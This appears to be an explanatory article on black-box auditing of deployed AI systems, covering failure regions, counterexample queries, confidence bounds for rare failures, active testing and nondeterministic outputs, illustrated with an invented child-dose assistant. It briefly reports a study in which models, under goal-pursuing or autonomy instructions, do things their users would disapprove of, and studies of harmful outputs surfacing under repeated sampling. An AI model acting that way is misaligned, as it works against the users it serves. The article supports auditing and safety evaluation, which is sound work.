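# Black-box auditing of deployed AI models: finding failure regions with counterexample queries

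## What an outside auditor can ask, and what counts as a failure region

Black-box auditing means testing an AI system by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without access to its internals. In Cen and Alur's *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, the auditor chooses inputs x₁, …, x_N and observes only the outputs f(x₁), …, f(x_N). The auditor cannot see the model's weights (the numbers set by training), internal activations, code or training data. Cen and Alur compare this with crash-testing a car, where an inspector with fuller access could also examine every component. A black-box audit cannot show what the developers intended, and researchers dispute whether it is enough for a rigorous verdict. But it is the only audit open to most people outside the company that runs the system, and the auditor need not redesign the test whenever the company changes the system behind the interface.

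Auditors usually want more than an average score, because a system that does well overall may do badly on some recognisable kind of input. A failure region is a set of inputs on which the system fails more often than a stated threshold. Live Science, in *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*, reports that researchers put more than 3.4 million prompts to 20 language models to see whether the models would accept false medical claims. The models accepted roughly one in three overall, but the rate was about 9% when a false claim was written in the casual style of an internet forum and 46% when the same claim was written in the style of a hospital discharge note.

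### Who audits from outside, and what they meet

Some outside auditors have legal powers. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate general-purpose AI models, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do so. *Article 92* of the AI Act, which grants these powers, provides for access through application programming interfaces (APIs, which let programs send queries) and also to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds model weights and hosting infrastructure to what the Commission may request. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A regulator with these powers is a black-box auditor only when it requests nothing beyond API access.

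Companies also hire evaluators, under contracts that fix the scope of the audit. Academics and journalists mostly work without the company's cooperation. *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice*, in The Straits Times, describes a study in the journal BMJ Open in which seven researchers put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots, using the free versions available in February 2025. Two experts independently rated every answer and judged nearly 20% of them highly problematic. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the physician Gounder reports what the US government's assistant got right and wrong on 37 questions. The method predates chatbots, and Cen and Alur cite a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks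 than identical ones with African-American-sounding names.

An outside auditor always tests a whole system rather than the model alone. The system includes the model, instructions that the operator wrote and users do not see, filters that block certain questions or answers, tools such as a search engine, and settings that control, among other things, how random the wording is. When an answer is wrong, the auditor cannot tell whether the model, a filter or a tool was at fault, but a verdict on the deployed system does not necessarily depend on knowing. It matters more that the parts can change separately. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a study of legal AI tools, points out that systems which keep a memory of earlier steps, fetch documents from outside stores and pass work between tools multiply the conditions that a tester must record with each result.

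Operators also charge for queries and limit how many a user may send per minute. Cen and Alur think it may even be proper to cap an auditor's queries, since an auditor with unlimited queries could in theory reconstruct the model. The Commission can write a minimum speed and throughput into its request for access, but a journalist has to take what the public interface allows. Judging the answers is often more expensive than obtaining them. In *ProEval*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) estimate that running comprehensive evaluations across several models and datasets costs thousands of dollars and takes days of computing. Practitioners therefore often use only 10 to 50 hand-picked cases, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

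### Failures, graders and real use

To count failures, an auditor needs a failure predicate, a rule that takes an input x and an output y and returns 1 if the output counts as a failure and 0 if not. In aviation the rule can be purely numerical. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) gives the requirement that two aircraft never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. A computer can check a simulated flight against that requirement without judgement. An answer in ordinary language needs a grader, a person or program that reads it and applies the predicate, and graders make errors.

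Many systems give different answers to the same question. Cen and Alur allow for this by treating the output as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the input. The failure probability of an input x, written r(x), is the share of repeated runs on x that fail.

The usage distribution, μ, records how often each kind of input occurs in real use, and the mass of a set of inputs S, written μ(S), is the share of real use that falls in S. Averaging r(x) over μ gives the overall failure rate. The operator can estimate μ from its logs, but an outside auditor seldom knows it. The researchers in the BMJ Open study wrote their questions to push the chatbots towards misleading answers, so The Straits Times warns that the error rates probably overstate what neutral wording would produce, but it also says that the questions, if anything, resemble what people really type. Without μ, nobody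 can tell which remark is closer to the truth. *From Process to Evidence* describes a bias in the opposite direction: an outsider can confirm only failures that show in the output, so the measured rate is a lower bound on the actual rate. That inference is sound when the sample follows real use and the grader raises no false alarms, but not when someone picked the questions because they were hard.

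Take an invented assistant that answers questions about children's medicine doses, and count an answer as a failure if the dose is wrong for the child. In 0.4% of the questions the parent gives the child's weight in pounds, and on each of these the assistant fails on 30% of repeats, perhaps because it sometimes reads the pounds as kilograms. It never fails on anything else. Its overall failure rate is therefore

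0.004 × 0.30 = 0.0012, or 0.12%.

The assistant is right 99.88% of the time overall, but when a parent gives a weight in pounds, it gets the dose wrong 30% of the time. If it receives 100,000 questions a day, 400 of them are in pounds, and about 120 of those answers are wrong.

### Three definitions of a failure region

The literature's formal definitions of a failure region do not always agree, even about the questions in pounds, which everyone would call one.

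Zhou and colleagues define it by subgroups. Let V(S) be the system's average score on inputs from S, drawn in proportion to real use, with higher scores better. A failure mode, as they call it, is a set S with

μ(S) ≥ ε and V(S) < q,

where ε is the smallest mass worth worrying about and q is the lowest acceptable average. They applied this to a program that extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. The program agreed with human annotators in 88% of cases overall, comfortably above the q of 0.83 that they set, while its accuracy in single categories ran from 58% to 100%.

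Whether the dose assistant has a failure mode depends heavily on ε. Zhou and colleagues set it at 0.05 in their experiments. The questions in pounds have a mass of only 0.004, so they are too few to count alone, and any admissible subgroup that contains them must also include questions that the assistant answers correctly. The worst subgroup of mass 0.05 has a failure rate of 0.0012 / 0.05 = 2.4%, hence an average score of 97.6%. An auditor who sets q at 0.9 will correctly report that the assistant has no failure mode. With the same q and an ε of 0.01, the assistant does have one, because it fails on 12% of the worst subgroup of that mass. That subgroup is not unique, because any correctly answered questions can make up the rest of it.

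Huang and colleagues look at inputs one by one. Their function f(x) measures how badly the system does on input x, so that here high values are bad, and the failure region is the superlevel set

X_λ = {x : f(x) ≥ λ},

that is, every input whose failure score reaches the threshold λ. If f is the failure probability r, a threshold of 0.2 picks out the questions in pounds and nothing else. A threshold of 0.5 leaves the region empty, although parents are still getting wrong doses. The usage distribution has no part in this definition (Huang and colleagues use it for a separate task, the estimation of the average score), so a bizarre question that no parent will ever ask belongs to the region as fully as a common one.

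*Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) defines failures as sequences of inputs. It represents the rule that the system must obey as a machine that accepts exactly the forbidden sequences, and checks whether the system can carry out any of them. The failure region is the set of forbidden sequences that the system can carry out. This definition suits systems whose behaviour depends on earlier inputs, because such a system can handle every step acceptably on its own and still break a rule over several steps. But the definition includes neither mass nor a threshold. It also assumes a deterministic system, in which a given sequence either always breaks the rule or never does. The dose assistant, however, breaks the rule on some repeats of the same sequence and obeys it on others. An auditor could count every sequence that can ever lead to a failure, but this would treat a 30%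 risk and a one-in-a-million risk alike.

These definitions come from software testing, model learning and safety validation, fields that long had little to do with AI assistants. Engineers have for decades tested software against its specification without examining its internals. Peled and colleagues trace the theory to a 1956 paper by Moore on how to infer the inner workings of an unknown machine by experiment and how to check that it conforms to a design. *Assessing Test Adequacy for Black-Box Systems without Specifications* describes how testing a hidden system is related to learning a model of it from examples. The survey *Model learning* credits Angluin with the decisive step in such learning, a 1987 proof that a learner can reconstruct a finite automaton (a machine with finitely many internal states) by asking two kinds of question. Corso and colleagues describe a different approach,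 used to validate aircraft and cars, in which engineers place the system in a simulator and search for disturbances, such as the movements of other traffic, that make it fail. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) brings language models into this approach by using one to devise test cases for a vision system meant to spot intruding aircraft.

### Membership queries and counterexample queries

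An outside auditor can ask only one of two kinds of question described in *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988). In both, a learner is trying to identify an unknown set L*. In a membership query, the learner names one element x and is told whether x is in L*. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole set L as its current guess. The reply is yes if L and L* are the same set. Otherwise it is no, together with an element that is in one set but not the other. Angluin calls this element a counterexample, and in auditing, "counterexample query" is a more descriptive name for an equivalence query.

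Let L* be the set of questions on which the dose assistant can fail. An auditor who claims that the assistant never fails is guessing that L* is empty, and a counterexample query would return a question in pounds. If the auditor then guessed that L* is exactly the set of questions in pounds, the reply would be yes and the audit would end.

Counterexample queries can be far more powerful than membership queries. Suppose a system fails on exactly one string of n binary digits. Angluin shows that an auditor with membership queries needs 2ⁿ − 1 of them in the worst case to identify that string, which is about a trillion for n = 40. One counterexample query about the claim "the system never fails" would return the string.

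No deployed system comes with an interface that answers counterexample queries. A user can ask a chat assistant for a question it gets wrong, but the reply is another output that somebody has to grade. Sending an input and reading the result is a membership query, though a noisy one, since the dose assistant answers a question in pounds correctly seven times in ten. Every black-box auditing method must therefore build its counterexample queries from many membership queries. In the simplest method, which Angluin describes, the auditor draws inputs at random, compares the system's behaviour on each with the claim, and stops at the first disagreement, which serves as the counterexample. If a large enough sample shows no disagreement, the auditor proceeds as though the answer had been yes. This "yes" is weaker than the one in the definition, because it means only that the claim is probably close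 to the truth, as measured on the distribution the inputs came from. An outsider who does not know the usage distribution has to substitute another.

### Refutation and proof

A single recorded wrong dose, given in answer to a question in pounds, refutes the claim that the dose assistant never fails, but no number of correct answers proves it. Cen and Alur mention the one exception. If a system is deterministic and has finitely many possible inputs, an auditor who tries them all knows its behaviour completely. This is impractical for text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments gives about 10⁴⁷ inputs of just ten fragments, and the dose assistant is not deterministic anyway. Zhou and colleagues describe the same asymmetry for regions, where finding a failure mode proves that the system is not robust, but passing a targeted set of tests does not certify that it is.

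The refutation holds only if the answer was graded correctly. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of the dose assistant's correct answers, ordinary traffic will produce about eight false alarms for every real failure. An auditor should therefore have a second grader confirm a counterexample before relying on it.

What counts as a failure also depends on the claim being audited. Corso and colleagues distinguish safety properties, which say that some bad event will not occur, from liveness properties, which say that some good event eventually will. A concrete counterexample refutes a safety property. But if the claim is that the assistant will eventually correct a wrong dose when the parent keeps asking, no finite record of uncorrected answers refutes it, because the correction might still come. A few counterexamples don't refute a claim about a failure rate either. The dose assistant does fail on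 fewer than 1% of questions, and an auditor who produces ten wrong answers in pounds has not contradicted that. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that red teaming, the deliberate search for bad behaviour, typically aims to collect as many failures as a budget allows and does not estimate how common or severe they are.

Proof is much harder than refutation, so it matters a good deal who has to supply it. Cen and Alur treat this as the choice of a null hypothesis, the assumption that stands until the evidence overturns it. If the law presumes that a system complies, the auditor must find enough evidence to reject that presumption, and the provider has no reason to help. If the law presumes that the system doesn't comply, the provider must supply the evidence. But passed tests alone could never prove that a system will never fail. For this presumption to work,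 the law must require something that a finite number of queries can support, such as a failure rate below a stated figure at a stated level of confidence.

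## How much a random sample of queries can show

The simplest audit that can support a claim of this kind is to draw m inputs at random from the usage distribution, send each one once and count the failures. Suppose for now that the auditor can draw independently from that distribution and that the grader makes no mistakes. Each query then fails with the same probability ε, the system's overall failure rate, and the number of failures follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. This holds even if the system's answer to the same input varies, because each query randomly samples both an input and an answer.

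### When every query passes

One query passes with probability 1 − ε, so all m pass with probability

(1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ e^(−εm).

The right-hand side equals η when

m = ln(1/η)/ε,

so this many queries find at least one failure with probability at least 1 − η. For a 95% chance, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is almost exactly 3, which means that the auditor needs about 3/ε queries.

The dose assistant fails on 0.12% of questions. An auditor who sends it 1,000 random questions has a 30% chance of seeing no failure, and needs about 2,500 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

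| Failure rate | Chance that 1,000 queries all pass | Queries for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 299 |
| 0.12% (dose assistant) | 30% | 2,495 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 29,956 |

The auditor does not know ε but can use the test results to bound it. If all m queries pass, the auditor rules out every failure rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. This gives a 95% confidence upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/m), or roughly 3/m. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 1,000 clean answers from the dose assistant, the bound is 0.30%, two and a half times the actual failure rate. The 95% confidence level describes the method. If many auditors use it, at most 5% of them will report a bound that is too low.

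Kaur compared these sample sizes with eight published test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Seven of the eight are large enough to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure if the model fails on 1% of queries, but none is large enough if it fails on 0.1%.

When failures are rare, a clean run should not change anyone's mind by much either. Suppose the dose assistant fails on either 0.12% or 0.06% of questions. The probability of a clean run of 1,000 questions is 30% at the higher rate and 55% at the lower, so a clean run raises the odds of the lower rate by a factor of only 1.8. Kaur turns this comparison into a planning rule. The auditor decides how much worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. If it is a hundred times worse, and both rates seemed equally likely beforehand, a clean run must raise the odds of the lower rate by a factor of 100.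 Distinguishing a rate of 1% from 0.5% then takes 915 prompts, but distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% takes 92,097.

### When some queries fail

If k of the m queries fail, the auditor can report an exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval. For 95% confidence, its upper end is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%:

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(m, j) pʲ (1 − p)^(m−j) = 0.025,

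where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j queries out of m. Its lower end is the rate at which k or more failures would have that probability.

An auditor who sends the dose assistant 2,500 random questions and receives three wrong doses will estimate the failure rate at 0.12%, which is the true rate. But the interval runs from 0.025% to 0.35%, so its upper end is 14 times its lower end. Small samples also give wide intervals when failures are common. In *PresenceBench* (2026), human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, or 3.61%, with an exact interval from 1.94% to 6.10%. For one of the models, they found 3 in 90, and the interval widens to 0.69% to 9.43%.

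These intervals assume independent draws, and test writers often break that assumption by producing many prompts from one template. If each template yields c prompts on average and the results within a template have correlation ρ, then m prompts carry about as much information as m/(1 + (c − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, a test of 1,000 prompts gives about as much information as 294 independent prompts. Kaur treats this formula as an approximation and recommends that evaluators also report an interval computed from a model of the correlation.

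Even a tight upper bound on the failure rate can allow many failures. A system that answers ten million queries a day and fails on 0.1% of them fails 10,000 times a day. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once a day on average, an auditor would need to grade 30 million queries, three days of its entire traffic, without finding a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure rates by query volume to estimate expected incidents. Its comparison between models depends on what counts as a failure. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its outputs, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14%.

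In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to extrapolate from testing to deployment. They measure how likely each test query is to produce a given behaviour and take the ten highest probabilities. Extreme value theory predicts that these probabilities, suitably transformed, lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries, so the researchers extend the line to forecast the risk for more queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecasts came within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse tests. The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and most of the experiments used probabilities reported by the model, which many interfaces don't provide.

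### Subgroups named in advance

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each prompt three times on each model and found an average failure rate of 14.4%. Yet 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs showed no failure, and a small subset accounted for most of the failures. In the more extreme case of the dose assistant, a random sample of 1,000 questions contains about four in pounds. If the assistant gets one of those four wrong, the exact 95% confidence interval for its failure rate on questions in pounds is 0.6% to 81%. Collecting 100 such questions by random sampling would take about 25,000 queries.

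An auditor who suspects that units matter can send 100 questions in pounds. This is an example of stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides the inputs into subgroups, or strata, before testing and draws at random within each. Nine questions in pounds give a 96% chance of finding at least one wrong dose, while random sampling needed about 2,500 questions for a 95% chance. If 30 of the 100 answers are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate in that region is 21% to 40%.

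The auditor estimates the overall failure rate by multiplying each stratum's measured rate by its mass and adding the results, so the masses have to be known. For a fixed budget, this estimate is most precise when the number of queries in each stratum is proportional to its mass times √(r(1 − r)), where r is the stratum's failure rate. This rule, called Neyman allocation, assigns few queries to strata where the system is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The auditor has to guess r beforehand or estimate it from a pilot test.

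Testing more subgroups raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose an auditor tests 20 subgroups, none of which is bad, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. In the zero-failure calculation, this replaces ln(1/η) with ln(K/η) for K subgroups. Bounding the failure rate of one subgroup at 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 clean queries. Bounding 100 subgroups at 1%, with 95% confidence that all the bounds hold, takes about 760 in each, or 76,000 in total. Most of the increase comes from the number of subgroups, since the correction multiplies the total by only about 2.5.

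The correction can still matter a lot when the evidence is weak. *PresenceBench* recorded 6 safety failures in 72 cases when models ran under an added response policy and 1 in 72 without it. If the policy made no difference, an imbalance at least that large would occur with probability 0.116. Holm's correction, which is less conservative than Bonferroni's, raises that figure to 0.579, and the researchers do not claim that the policy had an effect.

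Both corrections account for only the tests the auditor planned. An auditor who looks at the failures first and then picks a subgroup that contains them has in effect tested every subgroup they might have picked, so they need fresh queries or a test designed for adaptive choice.

### The sampling frame

All of this assumes that the auditor can draw from the usage distribution μ, which is where random sampling is weakest for an outsider. The auditor actually draws from a sampling frame, the inputs at hand, which has its own distribution ν. A region S with failure rate r contributes ν(S)·r to the measured failure rate and μ(S)·r to the rate in real use. If inputs from S are w times as common in real use as in the auditor's sample, then μ(S) = w·ν(S), and the audit understates the region's contribution by a factor of w.

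Suppose the auditor of the dose assistant lives in a country that uses kilograms, and only 0.04% of the audit questions are in pounds. Then w is 10, the failure rate on audit questions is about 0.012%, and there is a 74% chance that all 2,500 queries pass. More queries from the same frame would estimate this rate more precisely, but it would still differ from the failure rate in use. An auditor who knew w could correct for the difference by multiplying the failures in pounds by w, but this doesn't work if the frame contains no questions in pounds. As Kaur points out, passing every query from a test distribution puts no upper bound on the failure rate in use unless the auditor assumes some link between the test distribution and the queries in use.

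Public chat logs are skewed too. Kaur compared two sets of adversarial prompts with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations. Prompts within the test sets had a textual similarity score of about 0.18 with one another and under 0.06 with the logged queries. Kaur takes the logs to represent ordinary use, but *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes them as evaluation sessions, in which people probed and compared models and often opened with adversarial or explicit prompts. That description seems more accurate, since the conversations come from a model demonstration and a site for comparing chatbots, so Kaur's comparison is probably weak evidence about ordinary traffic.

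*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) uses another collection, WildChat, with 529,428 conversations after filtering, to approximate ordinary traffic more closely. The researchers checked by hand only the outputs that their detectors had flagged. They could estimate how many flags were correct, but not how common the problem was, because they hadn't looked for cases the detectors missed.

Operators have better sampling frames, but even theirs are incomplete. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new models will misbehave. The sample excludes business and API traffic, temporary chats, users who have not agreed to such use of their data, and any conversation with a file attached, such as one in which a parent uploads a photograph of a medicine label.

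### The same estimate from fewer labels

When experts have to judge the answers, the auditor may care more about saving labels than about saving queries. Active testing does this by choosing which inputs to label. In Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, the tester starts with a pool of N unlabelled inputs. A surrogate, here a language model shown a few labelled examples, predicts where the system will do badly, and the tester draws those inputs more often. A plain average over such a sample would make the system look worse than it is, so the estimate weights each result:

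R̂ = (1/M) Σ vₘℓₘ, with vₘ = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] · [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1].

Here M is the number of labels, ℓₘ is the loss (a measure of error) on the m-th input drawn, and qₘ is the probability of drawing that input from those remaining. The weight is 1 if every remaining input was equally likely to be drawn, and lower if the drawn input was likelier than that. A poor surrogate makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still right on average as long as every input has some chance of selection.

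With the same number of labels, the error was typically 25% to 50% lower under active testing than under random sampling. The tests covered text classification with older open models, and calculating the loss required the probability that the model gave to each label. Active testing did badly on one set of film reviews because many labels were wrong. The method seeks out examples with high loss, and 75% of the 45 examples with the highest loss had incorrect labels.

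Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that two adaptations of this method to free-text answers did no better than random sampling. When the surrogate is confident about an input on which the system fails, that failure receives a very large weight. They therefore use the surrogate, a smaller model, only to sort the questions into groups (strata). It answers each question ten times, and they group the questions by how much the ten answers disagree in meaning. They use approximate Neyman allocation to decide how many questions to label in each group, then choose those questions at random. The stratified method needs only the system's text output. It reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 28% on four benchmarks, for example from 30 to 22 for GPT-5.4 on a set of graduate-level science questions. But all four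 benchmarks have answers that a program can check against a key.

*Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weights but turns each multiple-choice question into a statement that the model must call true or false. Its best rule for choosing questions cut the estimation error by about 40% on medical and science questions. Choosing the questions on which the model was least confident, without further adjustment, nearly doubled the error. The rules use the model's own probabilities, so they work only with interfaces that supply them. *AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) did best in 26 of 32 settings, but it needs the model's internal activations, so an outside auditor can't use it.

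All these methods estimate the average over a pool, so any flaw in the pool carries over to their estimates. None of the experiments involved failures as rare as the dose assistant's. A 28% reduction would cut its 2,500 queries to 1,800, but only if the surrogate rated questions in pounds as difficult.

Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, save queries for a different kind of system, a classifier that takes a fixed list of n features and returns one of two labels. With features and labels coded as ±1, any such classifier h is a sum

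h(x) = Σ_S ĥ(S)ψ_S(x),

with one term for each subset S of the features. If all combinations of features are equally likely, ψ_S(x) is the product of the features in S, and the coefficient ĥ(S) measures how closely the output follows that product. There are 2ⁿ coefficients, but their squares add up to 1, so only a few can be large. To find those, the auditor puts all the subsets in one bucket and splits it repeatedly, using queries to estimate the sum of squares in each part and discarding any part below a threshold.

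The auditor uses the large coefficients to estimate how often small changes to the input alter the output, and how much two groups of people differ in their share of favourable decisions. For the first estimate, Ajarra and colleagues derive a number of queries that grows as 1/a as the tolerated error a shrinks, compared with 1/a² for random sampling. Their formula for the share of altered outputs needs a correction. It sets this share equal to a weighted sum of squared coefficients, but the sum is 1 for a classifier that always returns the same label, when the share should be 0. The correct share is (1 − S)/2, where S is the sum.

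The number of queries needed to estimate the difference between groups grows as 1/a², but the auditor still had a lower error than random sampling in all nine combinations of dataset and model. On records of criminal defendants, with a simple logistic model, the error fell from 0.077 to 0.006. On survey data about drug use, with a random forest, it fell only from 0.127 to 0.120. Neither quantity is a failure rate. To use the method on the dose assistant, an auditor would first have to reduce each parent's typed question to a short list of features, such as the child's age and the unit of weight, and mark each answer as right or wrong.

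## Systems that answer differently each time

A judgment that an answer is right or wrong applies only to that answer. The dose assistant may reply differently when another parent types the same question in pounds. This variation doesn't invalidate an estimate of the overall failure rate from random queries, but it matters a great deal to an auditor who wants to make a claim about one particular input.

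### Where the variation comes from

Much of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each one, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, and in theory the same input then always produces the same output.

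Some interfaces still let an outsider set the temperature, but several no longer do. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that have no effect on the model, and OpenRouter reports the same change for Claude Opus 4.7. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested language models on a graduate economics exam, reports that requests to OpenAI's reasoning models fail if they set the temperature and go directly to OpenAI. If they go through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, they succeed but the setting has no effect. DeepSeek's reasoning model also accepts the setting without applying it. An auditor who asks for temperature 0 may therefore change nothing and get no warning.

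Setting a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, is no more reliable. OpenAI promises only a best effort to return the same result for the same seed. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that answers often vary somewhat even when the seed and the server's reported configuration match. According to a user's post in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, OpenAI has deprecated the seed in one of its interfaces and left it out of another.

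Even true greedy decoding varies in practice. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

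The answers differ because a computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in a total can change which one the model selects, and everything written afterwards depends on that choice. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control.

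In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how the test scores of four models varied under greedy decoding across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. The deviation was zero when they used 32-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit. They attribute the differences partly to parallel threads finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab quote and reject this explanation, because the calculations that produce an answer add numbers in a fixed order for a given batch. The results fit either account, because Yuan and colleagues deliberately varied the batch size and hardware.

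The operator can remove this source of variation. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant calculations with versions that do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode based on the same idea in SGLang, open-source software for running models on a server. Whoever starts the server can switch this mode on, but an outside auditor cannot. The mode made the server about 34% slower on average, and it lets users make even random sampling repeatable by supplying a seed. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a remedy that adds less than 4% to the response time but does not guarantee identical outputs.

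Routing can also make answers vary. One name may stand for several models, or for different models at different times. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* says that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to "gpt-5.6-sol". An auditor with API access can often request a specific model by its full name. But if the operator of the dose assistant sends some questions to a cheaper model, the auditor can't see or stop this.

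The hidden context may also change between runs. Operators edit their instructions, insert the current date, retrieve documents and store facts about the user. The auditor can start each repeat in a new conversation and, if the interface allows it, turn off memory and search, but cannot hold the operator's instructions fixed. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) measured how instructions and other factors affect how often models do things their users would disapprove of, using over 600,000 samples from 23 models. Instructions to pursue a goal, to act independently or to avoid such behaviour were among the factors with the largest effects.

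An auditor who can switch the variation off should usually leave it on, because people use the system at its normal settings. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) can hide a failure. If the correct dose is the most likely answer to a question that gives a child's weight in pounds, the assistant may give that dose every time under greedy decoding, yet give parents a wrong dose 30% of the time at normal settings. Angell, Singhal and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models, once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times with random sampling (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026). A second model judged whether each output was harmful.

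| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy output | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

### A counterexample as a claim about a probability

One correctly graded wrong dose still refutes the claim that the assistant never fails. But few operators claim that, and the auditor usually wants to say that the assistant fails often on this input. One output is very weak evidence for that claim about the failure probability r(x). The operator may try the same question and get the right dose, but this doesn't show that the auditor made a mistake. If the assistant fails on a question 30% of the time, a single try succeeds 70% of the time, and three tries in a row all succeed 34% of the time.

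The number of repeats k needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure follows from the zero-failure formula, applied now to a single input:

(1 − r)ᵏ ≤ 0.05, so k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r).

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, an auditor needs to send an input 9 times if it fails 30% of the time, and 149 times if it fails 2% of the time. A single pass rules out very little, because each of the dose assistant's bad inputs also passes 70% of the time.

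When auditors estimate how often an input fails, they should exclude the runs that drew their attention to it. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 inputs three times each, and every input fails 2% of the time. On average, about one input will fail at least twice, which looks like a failure probability of 67% or more. Fresh runs of that input will give a figure closer to 2%, an effect known as regression to the mean. Järviniemi and colleagues met the same problem when designing their tests. Their first versions typically produced no bad behaviour, so they had to modify the tests until some appeared. They warn that if researchers adjust a scenario until it produces bad behaviour and then change a detail, the behaviour will probably become rarer whichever detail they change.

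To confirm a counterexample, the auditor chooses the input and the number of fresh runs in advance. If a question in pounds gives 9 wrong doses in 30 fresh runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for its failure probability is 15% to 49%. The auditor can therefore reject a claim that the question fails on fewer than 10% of runs.

The interval assumes that the runs are independent, which is doubtful if the auditor sends all 30 within a minute. If the operator routes questions between a good model and a bad one, and keeps each user with the same model for an hour, all 30 will probably pass or most will fail. It is safer to spread the repeats over different days and, where the rules of the service permit it, different accounts. Each repeat also needs its own conversation, because in a continuing conversation the earlier answers become part of the input. (A system that varies and also remembers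 calls for the learning of probabilistic automata, which belongs with finite-state models.)

### New inputs or more repeats

With a fixed budget of N queries, every repeat of an old input costs the auditor a new one. Suppose the auditor draws n inputs at random from the usage distribution and runs each k times, so that N = nk. The variance of the measured failure rate is

B/n + W/(nk) = (kB + W)/N,

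where B is the variance of r(x) from one input to another, and W is the average of r(x)(1 − r(x)), the variance between runs of the same input. For a fixed N, the right-hand side grows with k. One run per input is therefore best for estimating the average rate, unless all inputs have the same failure probability. In that case B is zero and the split makes no difference.

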